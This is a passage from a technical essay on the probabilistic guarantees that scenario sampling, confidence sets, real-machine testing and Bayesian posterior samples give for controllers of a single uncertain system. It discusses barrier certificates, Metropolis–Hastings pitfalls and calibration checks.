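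Engineers sometimes design for a set without establishing its coverage. *From Noise to Knowledge* (2026) estimates a polytope of models (a flat-faced region determined by its corners) from noisy data and designs a controller that works for every model in it. The true system may lie outside the polytope, so the controller isn't guaranteed in advance to stabilize it, though it did in all ten simulated trials. By the formula for testing a fixed controller, ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. A set with known coverage would have limited the probability of failure without any trials, but might have led to a more cautious controller.

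### Sampling the confidence set

Proving that a controller works on an entire confidence set can be intractable, so an engineer might instead draw scenarios uniformly from the set and certify that the controller fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of it. This does not imply that the controller fails on the real system with probability at most $\alpha + \epsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the set misses the real system. That bound treats $\epsilon$ as the probability of failure when the set contains the real system, but $\epsilon$ only bounds the fraction of the set on which the controller fails.

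A simple example shows that this is wrong. An engineer measures $\theta^*$ once and obtains $y = \theta^* + e$, where the noise $e$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$. The interval $[y-1,\, y+1]$ always contains $\theta^*$, so $\alpha = 0$. Suppose the controller fails only when $\theta$ is between 0.49 and 0.51. This band has width 0.02 and the interval has length 2, so the band never occupies more than 1 percent of the interval. An engineer who could calculate this share exactly, without sampling, would correctly certify a violation probability of at most 0.01 in every repetition.

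If $\theta^*$ is 0.5, the controller fails in every repetition, so the error rate for this system is 100 percent, even though $\alpha+\epsilon$ is 1 percent. The error rate is zero for a system outside the band, and no system has an error rate of 1 percent.

The mistake is easy to make because the position of $\theta^*$ within the interval is uniformly random. Its distance from the lower end is $1-e$, which is uniform between 0 and 2. If the controller always failed on the lowest 1 percent of each interval, perhaps because the engineer redesigned the controller around each new $y$, it would fail on the real system in exactly 1 percent of repetitions. But here the failure band stays in the same place while the interval moves, so when $\theta^*$ is 0.5, it is in the band wherever the interval lies.

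In practice the engineer would sample, and 1,375 uniform draws would almost certainly hit a band that fills 1 percent of the interval. They could miss a narrower band. If its width is 0.002, a system in the band would receive a certified controller in about a quarter of repetitions, and all of those controllers would fail. If its width is 0.00002, this would happen in nearly 99 percent of repetitions. With more draws, the band only has to be narrower to be missed as often, so no finite number of passes limits the error rate for every $\theta^*$.

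In *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025), the violation probability applies to a randomly chosen plant model. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* that scenario methods require the samples and the ground truth to "follow the same distribution". The coverage of a confidence set doesn't establish that they do.

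### From a small failure set to a small violation

The counterexample depends on the controller failing badly in a narrow band and working well on both sides of it. If performance can't change that abruptly, a small failure set implies that the worst failure is mild. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) derives a bound from this idea.

Let $f(x,\theta)$ measure how far design $x$ is from meeting its requirement on $\theta$, so that only positive values are violations. Suppose $f$ is *Lipschitz* in $\theta$ with constant $L$, meaning that moving $\theta$ by a distance $r$ changes $f$ by at most $Lr$. The bound also needs a limit on how thinly the sampling distribution covers any part of the set. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues require a function $g$ such that every ball of radius $r$ has probability at least $g(r)$. They show that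 if the violation probability is at most $\epsilon$, the worst violation anywhere in the set is at most $L\,g^{-1}(\epsilon)$. Assif P. K. and colleagues required only that every open region have positive probability. That condition is enough for a result in the limit of infinitely many draws, but a finite number of draws needs an explicit lower bound such as $g(r)$.

The calculation is simplest when $m$ now stands for the number of parameters, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the computer samples them uniformly. Measure distance by the largest change in any single parameter. Suppose that some $\theta_0$ in this cube had $f(x,\theta_0) > Lr$. Then $f$ would be positive at every point within $r$ of $\theta_0$. Even if $\theta_0$ is a corner of the cube, these points fill a volume of at least $r^m$, so the violation probability would be at least $r^m$. Reversing the argument gives

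$$V(x) < r^m \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; f(x,\theta) \le Lr \;\text{ for every } \theta \text{ in the cube}.$$

In the example with the band, if $f$ changes by no more than 1 per unit of $\theta$, it can't exceed 0.01 anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51. If a controller crashes the machine when $\theta = 0.5$ but runs perfectly when $\theta = 0.48$, then $f$ must either have a much larger Lipschitz constant $L$ or jump, in which case it has none.

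To test a fixed controller, the engineer needs enough clean scenarios to certify $V < r^m$. The table uses $L = 1$, $r = 0.05$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$. The last column gives the number of points on a regular grid with spacing 0.1, which puts every point of the cube within 0.05 of a grid point.

| Parameters | Volume $r^m$ | Random scenarios | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 270 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | about 110,500 | 1,000 |
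| 6 | 0.000000016 | about 880 million | 1 million |

The ordinary certificate needs 1,375 scenarios for any number of parameters. Here the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of parameters, because a region of a given radius occupies a shrinking share of the cube. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues consider this growth inherent in the problem. A larger $L$ also increases the number of scenarios needed. If $L$ is 10, the engineer has to reduce $r$ to 0.005 to keep the same limit on the violation, and with three parameters this raises the requirement from about 110,500 scenarios to about 110 million.

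The grid needs fewer points than random sampling here, and its guarantee involves no $\beta$ because the Lipschitz condition extends the result at each grid point to everything near it. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) describe both versions in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*. Neither guarantee includes a violation level, and only the one from random draws includes a confidence level. They consider the absence of a violation level important for safety-critical systems, since a violation level tolerates failures that are rare but potentially critical. Both versions depend on a valid upper bound for $L$. An engineer who estimates $L$ from the steepest change among the sampled points could miss a steep region for the same reason that the test can miss a narrow band.

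### Slight violations and how to remove them

A bound of $Lr$ still allows slight violations, which are normal in scenario optimization. In a small example by Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, the task is to find the largest $x$ that doesn't exceed any number between 0 and 1. The answer is 0, but a scenario program returns the smallest of its $N$ draws, which is above 0 with probability one if the distribution has no point masses. The solution therefore violates the full requirement however many scenarios the engineer uses, but the violation is usually small. Under uniform sampling, the solution exceeds 0.05 only if every draw does. The probability of this is $0.95^N$, which falls below one in a million at $N = 270$, the first entry in the table.

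An engineer who wants no violation at all can require a margin. If a controller satisfies $f \le -Lr$ on every scenario, then, with the same confidence, it satisfies $f \le 0$ on the whole set. Samari and colleagues present a check of this kind that the engineer carries out after solving the scenario program. If the check fails, the engineer has to reduce $r$ or find a design with more margin.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues used their bound to design a filter that detects intrusions into the control system of a power network. The uncertain quantity was a load disturbance over four seconds. A single number between 0 and 1 determined its shape, so the calculation behaved as if there were one uncertain parameter. They needed 22,618 scenarios, many of them because they had to choose 55 filter coefficients. With 99 percent confidence, the filter's response to the worst disturbance in this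 family is at most 0.0005 above the worst response in the sample. In *On objective function value performance of the scenario approach under regularity conditions*, Wang and Jungers later derived tighter limits on the objective value of the best robust design under the same conditions.

For one real system, a simpler argument avoids the dependence on the number of decision variables. For any fixed $\theta^*$ in the cube, a uniform draw lands within $r$ of $\theta^*$ with probability at least $r^m$, so all $N$ draws miss this neighbourhood with probability at most $(1-r^m)^N$. If at least one draw lands there, the design meets its requirement on that draw, and the Lipschitz condition then gives $f(x,\theta^*) \le Lr$. Whether a draw lands near $\theta^*$ does not depend on how many variables the optimizer adjusts, so the numbers in the table apply to designed controllers as well as to tested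 ones, provided that $L$ is valid for every design the optimizer might choose. This argument limits the error rate separately for each possible $\theta^*$, which is weaker than a bound on the whole set but sufficient for one system.

Prajapat and colleagues prove a theorem of this type for a system whose entire equation of motion is partly unknown. They draw candidate functions from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, after fitting it to data. They don't assume that the true function comes from this distribution. They assume that it is fixed and that its roughness, as measured by a certain norm, is below a known limit. From this they calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a single draw is close to the truth everywhere. With

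$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

draws, at least one is close with probability $1-\delta$ or more, where half of $\delta$ covers the possibility that noisy data misled the calculation of $p$. For $p = 10^{-4}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 36,900 draws. The controller then keeps the predicted motion safe for every drawn function, with a margin for the remaining distance to the true one. As the required closeness $r$ shrinks, the number of draws grows very fast. For a common type of Gaussian process with $d$ inputs, the upper bound on it is exponential in a power of $1/r$ that increases with $d$.

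With the confidence set, the engineer can now validly add two error rates. The set misses $\theta^*$ in at most a share $\alpha$ of experiments, and the computer's draws are misleading in at most a share $\beta$ of repetitions. So for every $\theta^*$, the real system violates the constraint by more than $Lr$ with probability at most $\alpha+\beta$ over repetitions of both the experiment and the draws. The violation level $\epsilon$ no longer appears in the sum because the Lipschitz condition has converted it into a limit on the size of the violation.

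Some problems have other structure that serves the same purpose with less effort. If performance only gets worse as friction rises, checking the upper end of the confidence interval verifies the controller for the entire interval. Samari and colleagues mention this kind of monotonicity as a way to avoid Lipschitz assumptions. Another way is to know that the system is linear. If the measurements also contain no noise, one sufficiently varied run determines the system's behaviour exactly.

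### Testing the real machine

An engineer can also avoid sampling parameters by running the real machine. When an arm with friction $\theta^*$ lifts parcels whose shapes vary, each test run combines a new disturbance $w$ with the same $\theta^*$. The probability of failure on a run, $q(\theta^*)$, is therefore a frequency for this particular arm, and the engineer can estimate it without knowing $\theta^*$, choosing a distribution for it or writing down a model. As before, 299 clean runs show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 percent. If one run fails, the engineer can reach the same limit with 473 runs in total.

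The scenarios now vary only the disturbances. If an engineer simulates 299 random combinations of friction and parcels, the violation probability is an average over hypothetical arms with different friction. In 299 runs on the real arm, friction always has its true value, so the 1 percent applies to the runs the owner will see, as long as those resemble the test runs.

The main assumption is that the test runs resemble later use. The runs must be independent, the parcels must come from the same mix as in later use, and the arm must not change, for instance through wear. If the engineer adjusts the controller after a failure, the count has to start again. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a scenario bound that needs no model, only measurements of the system's dynamics at sampled perturbations. When an engineer chooses the perturbations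 in this way, the result is a real frequency, but it applies to the chosen perturbations and not necessarily to the ones the machine will encounter.

Independent runs on a physical system are also time-consuming, costly and disruptive to normal operation, according to Samari and colleagues, who conclude that methods which need many of them mainly suit simulators. For a single arm, the time needed depends on the failure rate one wants to exclude. At five minutes per run, 299 runs take about 25 hours. Limiting the failure rate to one in a million at the same confidence takes almost 3 million runs, or about 28 years of continuous running. When a failure would destroy the machine or injure someone, even 299 runs may be too many to attempt without other evidence that the controller is safe.

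### What each route costs

| Route | Main assumptions | What it guarantees for $\theta^*$ | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence set, every member verified | Correct model form, conditions on the noise | Failure in at most a share $\alpha$ of repetitions | Measurements and a worst-case proof |
| Confidence set, sampled | The same | No useful limit on the error rate | Scenarios, in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ |
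| Confidence set, sampled, with a Lipschitz bound | The same, and a valid $L$ | Violation above $Lr$ in at most a share $\alpha+\beta$ of repetitions | Scenarios, in proportion to $1/r^m$ |
| Tests on the real system | Constant system, independent runs, realistic conditions | Failure rate at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$ | Real runs, in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ |

The first and third routes both depend on $\alpha$, which is harder to make tiny than $\beta$. An engineer can reduce $\beta$ in simulation by running the computer for longer, but reducing $\alpha$ requires accepting a larger set or collecting more data from the machine. With sign-perturbed sums, ten measurements of a single parameter allow 1,024 sign patterns. Two of these, which flip either all the signs or none, always give a sum as large as the reference sum. This hardly matters at $\alpha = 5$ percent. But at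 $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, these two patterns come up so often among the million or more sums that the set will almost always be the entire line, and no controller can be verified on it.

Measurements can also greatly reduce the number of simulations needed. Suppose an engineer has six uncertain parameters and a requirement with $L = 1$ on the original ranges, and identification data halve the range of each parameter. Rescaling the new ranges to the unit cube reduces $L$ to 0.5, so the engineer can double $r$ to 0.1 and still limit the violation to 0.05. The number of random scenarios falls from about 880 million to about 14 million, a factor of 64.

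## Bayesian guarantees from posterior samples

An owner who is willing to state a credence about $\theta^*$ can make the violation level apply directly to the one real system, by having the computer draw its scenarios from that credence. Let $D$ be the measurements from the real system and $p(\theta)$ the owner's prior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior,

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta),$$

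where the *likelihood* $p(D \mid \theta)$ measures how probable the data would be if the parameter were $\theta$. If the posterior is the sampling distribution and $F(x)$ is the failure set of design $x$, then

$$V(x) = \Pr\{\theta^* \in F(x) \mid D\}.$$

When the scenarios are sampled from the posterior, the violation probability is the owner's credence that this design fails on this system. A certificate at $\epsilon = 0.05$ limits that credence to 5 percent, apart from the sampling error that $\beta$ covers. With uniform sampling, $\epsilon$ had to be multiplied by a factor to get a limit on credence, which in one earlier example raised it from 1 percent to 20 percent.

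### Sampling plausible systems

*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to safety by looking for a *forward invariant* set, a region of states that the system never leaves once it has entered. If every state in the region is acceptable, a system that starts there stays safe forever. The equations of motion contain unknown parameters, and some states are latent, meaning no sensor measures them.

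Their test case is the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of a nerve cell with two states:

$$x_{1,t+1} = x_{1,t} + 0.1\,(x_{1,t} - x_{2,t} - x_{1,t}^3),$$
$$x_{2,t+1} = x_{2,t} + 0.1\,(\theta_1 x_{1,t} + \theta_2 x_{2,t} + \theta_3).$$

A sensor takes 2,000 noisy measurements of $x_1$, and $x_2$ is not measured. No disturbance acts on the motion, so for each $\theta$ a given set is either invariant or not.

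The prior treats the three parameters as independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 0.1. A similar prior covers the state at the start of the measurements. Nobody can write down the resulting posterior as a formula, but a *Metropolis–Hastings* sampler can draw from it. Let $z$ stand for the parameters together with the starting state. From the current $z$, the sampler proposes a nearby $z'$ at random, simulates the trajectory that $z'$ implies, and computes the likelihood from the differences between this trajectory and the actual readings. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, it moves to $z'$ with probability

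$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(D \mid z')\,p(z')}{p(D \mid z)\,p(z)}\right\}.$$

Otherwise it stays at $z$ and counts that value once more. The constant that normalizes likelihood times prior cancels in the ratio, so the sampler doesn't need to compute it. Over a long run, the sampler spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

The early values depend on where the sampler started, so Lefringhausen and colleagues discard them. They also drop 150 values between each value they keep and the next, because successive values resemble each other. This leaves 928 sampled systems, each of which is a scenario. They use 696 to build a candidate and the other 232 to test it.

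### A barrier function for every sampled system

The candidate is a *barrier function* $h$, a polynomial that is positive inside the proposed set and zero on its boundary. The optimizer looks for an $h$ that satisfies

$$h(f_\theta(x)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

for every state $x$ in the allowed region and all 696 sampled values of $\theta$, where $f_\theta(x)$ is the next state. If $h$ is not negative now, this condition prevents it from being negative at the next step, so the state can't cross the boundary.

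To prove the condition for infinitely many states, the solver tries to write the difference between its two sides as a sum of squared polynomials, with an extra term that limits the requirement to the allowed region. A sum of squares can't be negative, and searching for one is a convex problem. The method samples only the parameters, and the proof for each sampled system covers every state.

The candidate is then certified only if the sum-of-squares proof succeeds for all 232 test systems. The proof can fail for a system even when the set is invariant for it, so the test is conservative.

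According to their theorem, if the candidate passes, the set is invariant for the "true, unknown system" with probability at least $1-\delta$, with confidence at least $1-\beta$. They choose $\delta = 5$ percent and $\beta = 0.1$ percent, and get 232 test samples from a general scenario bound. Because the candidate is fixed before the test begins, the formula for testing a fixed controller also applies. It requires $0.95^N \le 0.001$, which needs only 135 samples. With 232 passes, it gives a violation level of 2.9 percent at the same confidence.

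### The premise about the prior

A scenario theorem concerns a new draw from the sampling distribution. Applying it to the real system depends on an assumption near the beginning of the paper: "The unknown system parameters and initial state are samples from these priors." If $\theta^*$ was drawn from the prior and the same model then produced the data, the real system follows the posterior just as the sampled systems do, and the proof treats it as one more scenario.

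Without this premise, the result means the same as the conventional certificates in earlier sections. The set fails to be invariant for at most 5 percent of the posterior weight, and it remains unknown whether that weight is related to $\theta^*$.

Lefringhausen and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that domain knowledge or earlier experiments can often provide a meaningful prior. This is a good reason to think that a sensible prior exists, but it isn't evidence that the real parameters were drawn from that prior, and the parameters of a one-off machine were not.

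### What the premise makes possible

Given the data, the premise makes $\theta^*$ *exchangeable* with the samples $\theta^{(1)}, \ldots, \theta^{(N)}$, which means every ordering of the $N+1$ values is equally probable. If you shuffled $\theta^*$ in with the samples, the values would give you no information about which one it was.

For convex scenario design, a guarantee follows in a few steps. The optimizer chooses a design with $d$ decision variables that works on the $N$ posterior samples. Now imagine solving the same problem with $\theta^*$ as an additional scenario. If the original design fails on $\theta^*$, adding $\theta^*$ must change the solution, so $\theta^*$ is a support constraint of the larger problem. At most $d$ of the $N+1$ scenarios are support constraints, and each scenario is equally likely to be the real system. Therefore

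$$\Pr\{\text{design fails on } \theta^* \mid D\} \le \frac{d}{N+1}.$$

With ten decision variables and 999 samples, the bound is 1 percent. It has no separate confidence parameter because it averages over both the computer's draws and the owner's uncertainty about $\theta^*$. Guaranteeing $V \le 0.01$ with $\beta = 10^{-5}$ required 2,942 samples for the same ten variables, but that guarantee also limits the probability of drawing samples for which $V$ exceeds 0.01 to at most $\beta$.

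Testing a finished candidate gives a stronger result. Let $v$ be its violation probability under the posterior. It passes $K$ independent tests with probability $(1-v)^K$ and fails on $\theta^*$ with probability $v$. Given the data and the candidate, these two events are independent, so

$$\Pr\{\text{passes } K \text{ tests and fails on } \theta^* \mid D\} = v(1-v)^K \le \frac{1}{K+1}\left(\frac{K}{K+1}\right)^K \approx \frac{1}{e(K+1)}.$$

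A candidate that violates the constraints with probability $v$ passes all $K$ tests and then fails on $\theta^*$ with probability $v(1-v)^K$. This product is small because a candidate that is likely to fail on $\theta^*$ is unlikely to pass the tests. It is largest at $v = 1/(K+1)$, so for $K = 232$ it is at most 0.16 percent for any candidate. Adding the two numbers in the theorem of Lefringhausen and colleagues would give a weaker limit of 5.1 percent for the same event.

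The 0.16 percent limit applies to a joint probability, taken before the test. The limit for a candidate that has passed is 0.16 percent divided by the probability of passing. If 72 percent of candidates pass, this gives 0.22 percent, but if only one in a thousand passes, the result is above 1 and useless. An owner with a flat prior on $v$ before the tests could instead use $1/(K+2)$, which gives a credence in failure of 0.43 percent after 232 passes. The previous sections showed why claims about the particular sample in hand need a prior of this kind.

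The premise also removes the error that arose from sampling a confidence set. In that example, the failure band filled at most 1 percent of the interval, yet the controller failed in every repetition on a system inside the band. If $\theta^*$ is instead drawn uniformly between $-100$ and $100$ before each repetition, then among repetitions in which the interval contains the whole band, $\theta^*$ lies in the band exactly 1 percent of the time. The band's share of the interval equals the probability of failure because $\theta^*$ varies as the prior describes.

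A posterior credence is also conditional on the data the owner actually has, so unlike the error rate $\alpha$ of a confidence set, it doesn't depend on how often other data would have led to a controller.

The owner can generate any number of test systems from one dataset. Generating more determines $V$ more precisely but does not reduce the uncertainty about $\theta^*$. Only more measurements or a better prior can make $V$ itself smaller.

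### Fifty runs with one true system

Lefringhausen and colleagues repeated their procedure 50 times with new data each time. The solver found a candidate in every run, and 36 of the 50 candidates passed all 232 tests. They had chosen the true parameters themselves, so they could check the 36 certified sets, and all were invariant for the true system. When they sampled from the prior, which does not use the measurements, instead of the posterior, the solver found no candidate in any run.

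The absence of failures in 36 cases is encouraging but weak evidence for a 5 percent bound on the failure rate. The 95 percent upper limit on that rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/36}$, or about 8 percent. Lowering the limit to 5 percent would take 59 certified sets without a failure.

The true parameters were also the same in all 50 runs, $(0.01, -0.005, 0)$, and only the noise and the starting state changed. The experiment therefore estimates how often the procedure fails on this one system, whereas the theorem concerns an average over systems drawn from the prior. This system was a favourable choice because the prior's standard deviation is 0.32, which puts every parameter within about 0.03 standard deviations of the prior mean.

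An earlier experiment had the same limitation. *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues, 2023) computed control inputs that satisfied the constraints on 200 posterior samples, then applied them to one true system. The constraints failed in 4 of 81 successful runs, or 4.9 percent, while the certified limit averaged 11.0 percent. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate from these runs is also about 11 percent.

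Testing the theorem under its own premise requires drawing a new $\theta^*$ from the prior for each run. *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (Lefringhausen, Springer and Hirche, 2025) did this with 100 simulated diabetes patients. Insulin plans based on posterior samples kept blood glucose within the safety limits for all 100, while plans based on a single nominal model failed to do so for 44. The paper does not derive a formal guarantee for this method.

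The largest experiment simulates a tomato farm. In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) drew a new crop from the prior in each of 200 runs and planned temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for the last 25 days before harvest. Each plan had to reach a target yield with at least 95 percent probability. They tested it on 5,000 posterior scenarios and allowed some failures, as long as the standard upper bound on the violation probability stayed below 5 percent. If a plan failed the test, they gave more weight to avoiding a shortfall and tried again, up to eight times, dividing $\beta$ among the attempts.

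The procedure certified a plan in 155 runs, and the crop met the target in all of them. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1.9 percent, well below the guaranteed limit of 5 percent. A planner that used the same data but relied only on a best estimate of the crop missed the target in 119 of 191 runs. The certified plans had a median cost 24 percent above that of a planner with perfect knowledge.

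These results support the theory and the software, but the experiment makes the premise true by design. A farmer's crop does not come from the simulation's prior. Lefringhausen and colleagues built that prior from published values for two tomato varieties and five legumes with similar growth, assuming independent normal distributions cut off at zero. A new tomato variety might not resemble those seven plants.

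### How much depends on the prior

A simple example shows what happens when $\theta^*$ is not a typical draw. The prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the engineer takes one measurement $y = \theta^* + e$, where the noise $e$ is also normal with variance 1. The posterior is then normal with mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$. The *credible interval* that contains 95 percent of the posterior credence is

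$$\frac{y}{2} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{y}{2} \pm 1.386.$$

For a fixed $\theta^*$, this interval covers the true value when $|e - \theta^*| \le 2.772$. The table compares its coverage with that of the usual confidence interval, $y \pm 1.96$, which uses no prior.

| True value $\theta^*$ | Credible interval covers | Confidence interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95% |
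| 2 | 78.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 95% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 95% |
| Average over the prior | 95% | 95% |

The credible interval is about 29 percent shorter because it pulls every estimate halfway towards zero, which helps for typical systems but hurts for unusual ones. A controller designed to work exactly on the credible interval fails in 5 percent of cases across a population that follows the prior, but in 59 percent of repetitions for a system with $\theta^* = 3$. Only about 1 system in 370 would be that far from the mean if the prior described a real population, but if the engineer chose the prior for convenience, nobody knows how unusual such a system is.

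Two owners with the same measurement can also reach very different certificates. Suppose the controller fails whenever $\theta$ exceeds 3, and the measurement is 3. An owner with the prior above, whose standard deviation is 1, has a credence in failure of 1.7 percent. An owner whose prior has a standard deviation of 3 has a credence of 38 percent. A certificate at $\epsilon = 0.02$ would be true for the first owner and false for the second, and drawing more posterior samples would not settle the disagreement.

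More measurements reduce the influence of the prior. For $\theta^* = 3$, coverage rises from 41 percent with one measurement to 86 percent with ten and 94 percent with a hundred. The 2,000 readings in the experiment with the nerve-cell model may therefore have made its prior fairly unimportant, but only for quantities that the data can determine. If two parameters affect the readings only through their sum, no amount of data will separate them, and credence about their difference will still come largely from the prior. A value with zero prior density will also have zero density in every posterior.

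Suppose another person's prior density is everywhere between $1/a$ and $a$ times the owner's. If the owner's posterior credence in failure is $V$, the other person's is at most $a^2V$. Bayes' rule multiplies both priors by the same likelihood and then rescales each result to integrate to one. The difference in priors can raise the weight on the failure set by a factor of at most $a$, and the rescaling can raise it by at most another factor of $a$. For $a = 2$, a limit of 5 percent becomes 20 percent. The two normal priors in the example do not meet this condition for any $a$, because their ratio grows without limit for large $\theta$.

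### When the samples are only approximately right

Even if the owner has the right prior, the theorems assume independent draws from the resulting posterior. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler produces exact draws only in the limit of an infinitely long run. In the farm study, Lefringhausen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous rule for how many early values to discard, and they rely on empirical checks.

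Correlated samples make a test look stronger than it is. If the 232 test systems came in clusters of ten nearly identical systems, they would contain about as much information as 23 independent ones. Passing all of them would then certify only that the violation probability is at most 26 percent, instead of 2.9 percent, at $\beta = 0.1$ percent.

Engineers can detect this kind of correlation by comparing successive values, which is how Lefringhausen and colleagues chose to discard 150 at a time. A region that the sampler never reached is much harder to notice. For example, a posterior might have two separate regions that explain the data, where the second has 10 percent of the credence and the candidate fails throughout it. If the sampler stays in the first region, the candidate passes every test and the correlations look fine, but the true credence in failure is 10 percent. In the farm study,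 each scenario came from its own independent chain, which removes correlation between scenarios, but if all the chains stop too early, they can share the same error. Sampling took 99 of the average run's 108 minutes, so engineers have a practical incentive to stop early.

The study of diabetes patients adds another approximation. The sampler can't solve the patient's equations exactly, so it uses a numerical method, which slightly changes the distribution it converges to. Lefringhausen and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in most cases. Faster *variational* methods replace the posterior with the best match from a convenient family of distributions. Their error is generally hard to quantify, which is why the farm study doesn't use them. If the sampler's distribution and the true posterior differ by at most $\tau$ in the probability they assign to every set, a limit of $\delta$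 on the violation probability becomes $\delta + \tau$, but $\tau$ is usually unknown.

Programming errors are another risk. After rejecting a proposal, a sampler must count the current value again. The printed algorithms in the barrier-certificate paper and the diabetes paper advance their counters only after an acceptance. The text of both papers describes the correct rule, so the algorithms may just be abbreviated, but code that followed them literally could produce the wrong probabilities. For example, if a parameter has two possible values with posterior probabilities of 95 and 5 percent, and the sampler always proposes the other value, recording only accepted moves makes it alternate between the two and gives each a probability of 50 percent.

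### When no parameter value is right

Assuming that $\theta^*$ comes from the prior also means assuming that some $\theta$ describes the real system exactly. In a second experiment, Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues replaced the correct form of the equations with a flexible family of generic functions. The inputs violated the constraints in only 2 of 77 successful runs. But they state that they can give no formal guarantee here, because the generic functions can't represent the true dynamics with arbitrary precision, so the assumption fails.

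With a wrong model, more data can make the result worse. In the normal example, suppose the sensor reads 0.5 too high and the model does not include this offset. With one measurement, the 95 percent credible interval covers the true value 94 percent of the time, averaged over the prior. With 100 measurements, coverage falls to 0.1 percent, because the posterior has become narrow around the wrong value. Scenarios drawn from this posterior would all look alike, and a controller that fails at $\theta^*$ could easily pass thousands of tests on them.

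### A credence without a random mechanism

A subjectivist would object to the demand for a process that drew $\theta^*$. Bruno de Finetti held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and people can have degrees of belief about constants. The owner can then replace the assumption that $\theta^*$ is a sample from the prior with the statement "Before seeing the data, my credence about $\theta^*$ was $p(\theta)$." Every step of the derivations above still works. Exchangeability now means that, given the data, the owner would accept the same bets about the real system as about any system the computer will sample.

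This reply is logically sound, but it changes the conclusion. The theorem now implies that a person who held this prior, believed the model and updated on the data should be at least 95 percent sure that the set is invariant. It no longer limits how often anything fails. Someone with a different prior, such as a regulator, has no reason to adopt the 95 percent figure. For a particular system, the posterior can also regularly give high credence to a false statement, as the case of $\theta^* = 3$ shows. The false confidence theorem generalizes this result.

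The rewording also requires the prior to express somebody's actual beliefs, and engineers often choose priors for other reasons. In the 2023 paper, Lefringhausen and colleagues used a type of prior that allows efficient sampling, and they mention that it may need adjusting to make successive samples less correlated. Such an adjustment is a reasonable way to get a sampler to work, but an owner who makes it no longer has a certificate about their own beliefs, unless the change is small enough for the factor $a^2$ to cover it.

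### Checking calibration

Credences are *calibrated* if statements that receive 95 percent credence are true 95 percent of the time. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test software in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. The computer draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, and runs the sampler on those data to obtain, say, 99 posterior draws. It then counts how many of these draws are smaller than the value that produced the data. If the sampler is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so a histogram of the counts from many repetitions should be flat.

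The test works because the original value is exchangeable with the posterior draws, the same property that gave the bound $d/(N+1)$. A design that only has to exceed every sampled value has $d = 1$. Such a design fails exactly when the original value is the largest of the 100 values, which happens 1 percent of the time.

The shape of a non-flat histogram helps identify the error. A hump in the middle means the computed posteriors are too wide on average, and peaks at both ends mean they are too narrow. Overly narrow posteriors are the dangerous case for a scenario certificate, because the test systems then vary less than they should.

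Talts and colleagues also explain that testing software with one fixed true value is a poor check, because correct software can fail after an unlucky measurement and faulty software can pass if it reports far too much uncertainty. This criticism applies to the 50 runs with one set of parameters.

A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient, because a sampler that ignores the data and always returns the prior also produces one, as *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) points out. The result also depends on which quantity the engineer ranks, as *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) discusses. For a controller, it makes sense to rank both the individual parameters and the margin by which the controller meets its requirement, since an error that is hard to see in each parameter may be obvious in the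 margin.

The original check averages over all datasets that are plausible under the prior, but the owner has only one. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, therefore propose a version that stays close to the real data. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes it, the computer draws a value from the posterior, simulates more data from that value, and reruns the sampler on the real and simulated data together. The drawn value should then be exchangeable with the new posterior draws.

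All these checks take the model as given, and the original version takes the prior as given too. Talts and colleagues stress that their check tests only the computation. In the normal example, correct software passes it, yet the credible interval covers $\theta^* = 3$ only 41 percent of the time. Testing the prior requires outcomes from real systems. If a company certifies 59 machines at 5 percent, drawn independently from the population it serves, and none of them fail, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most 5 percent. The owner of a single machine cannot run this test because they see only one outcome.

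## Separating uncertainty about the system from randomness in each run

A robot arm that lifts parcels has one friction coefficient $\theta^*$, but the parcel's shape $w$ changes from run to run. The barrier certificates in the previous section left out such disturbances, so each candidate system either passed or failed. With disturbances, each candidate system has a failure rate $q(\theta)$, and the arm's owner wants to know $q(\theta^*)$.

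### Pooled and nested constraints

Suppose that the engineer has a distribution over $\theta$, for example a posterior. A *pooled constraint* sets one limit on the probability of failure over $\theta$ and $w$ together:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta,w}\{\text{failure}\} = \mathbb{E}_\theta[q(\theta)] \le \bar\epsilon.$$

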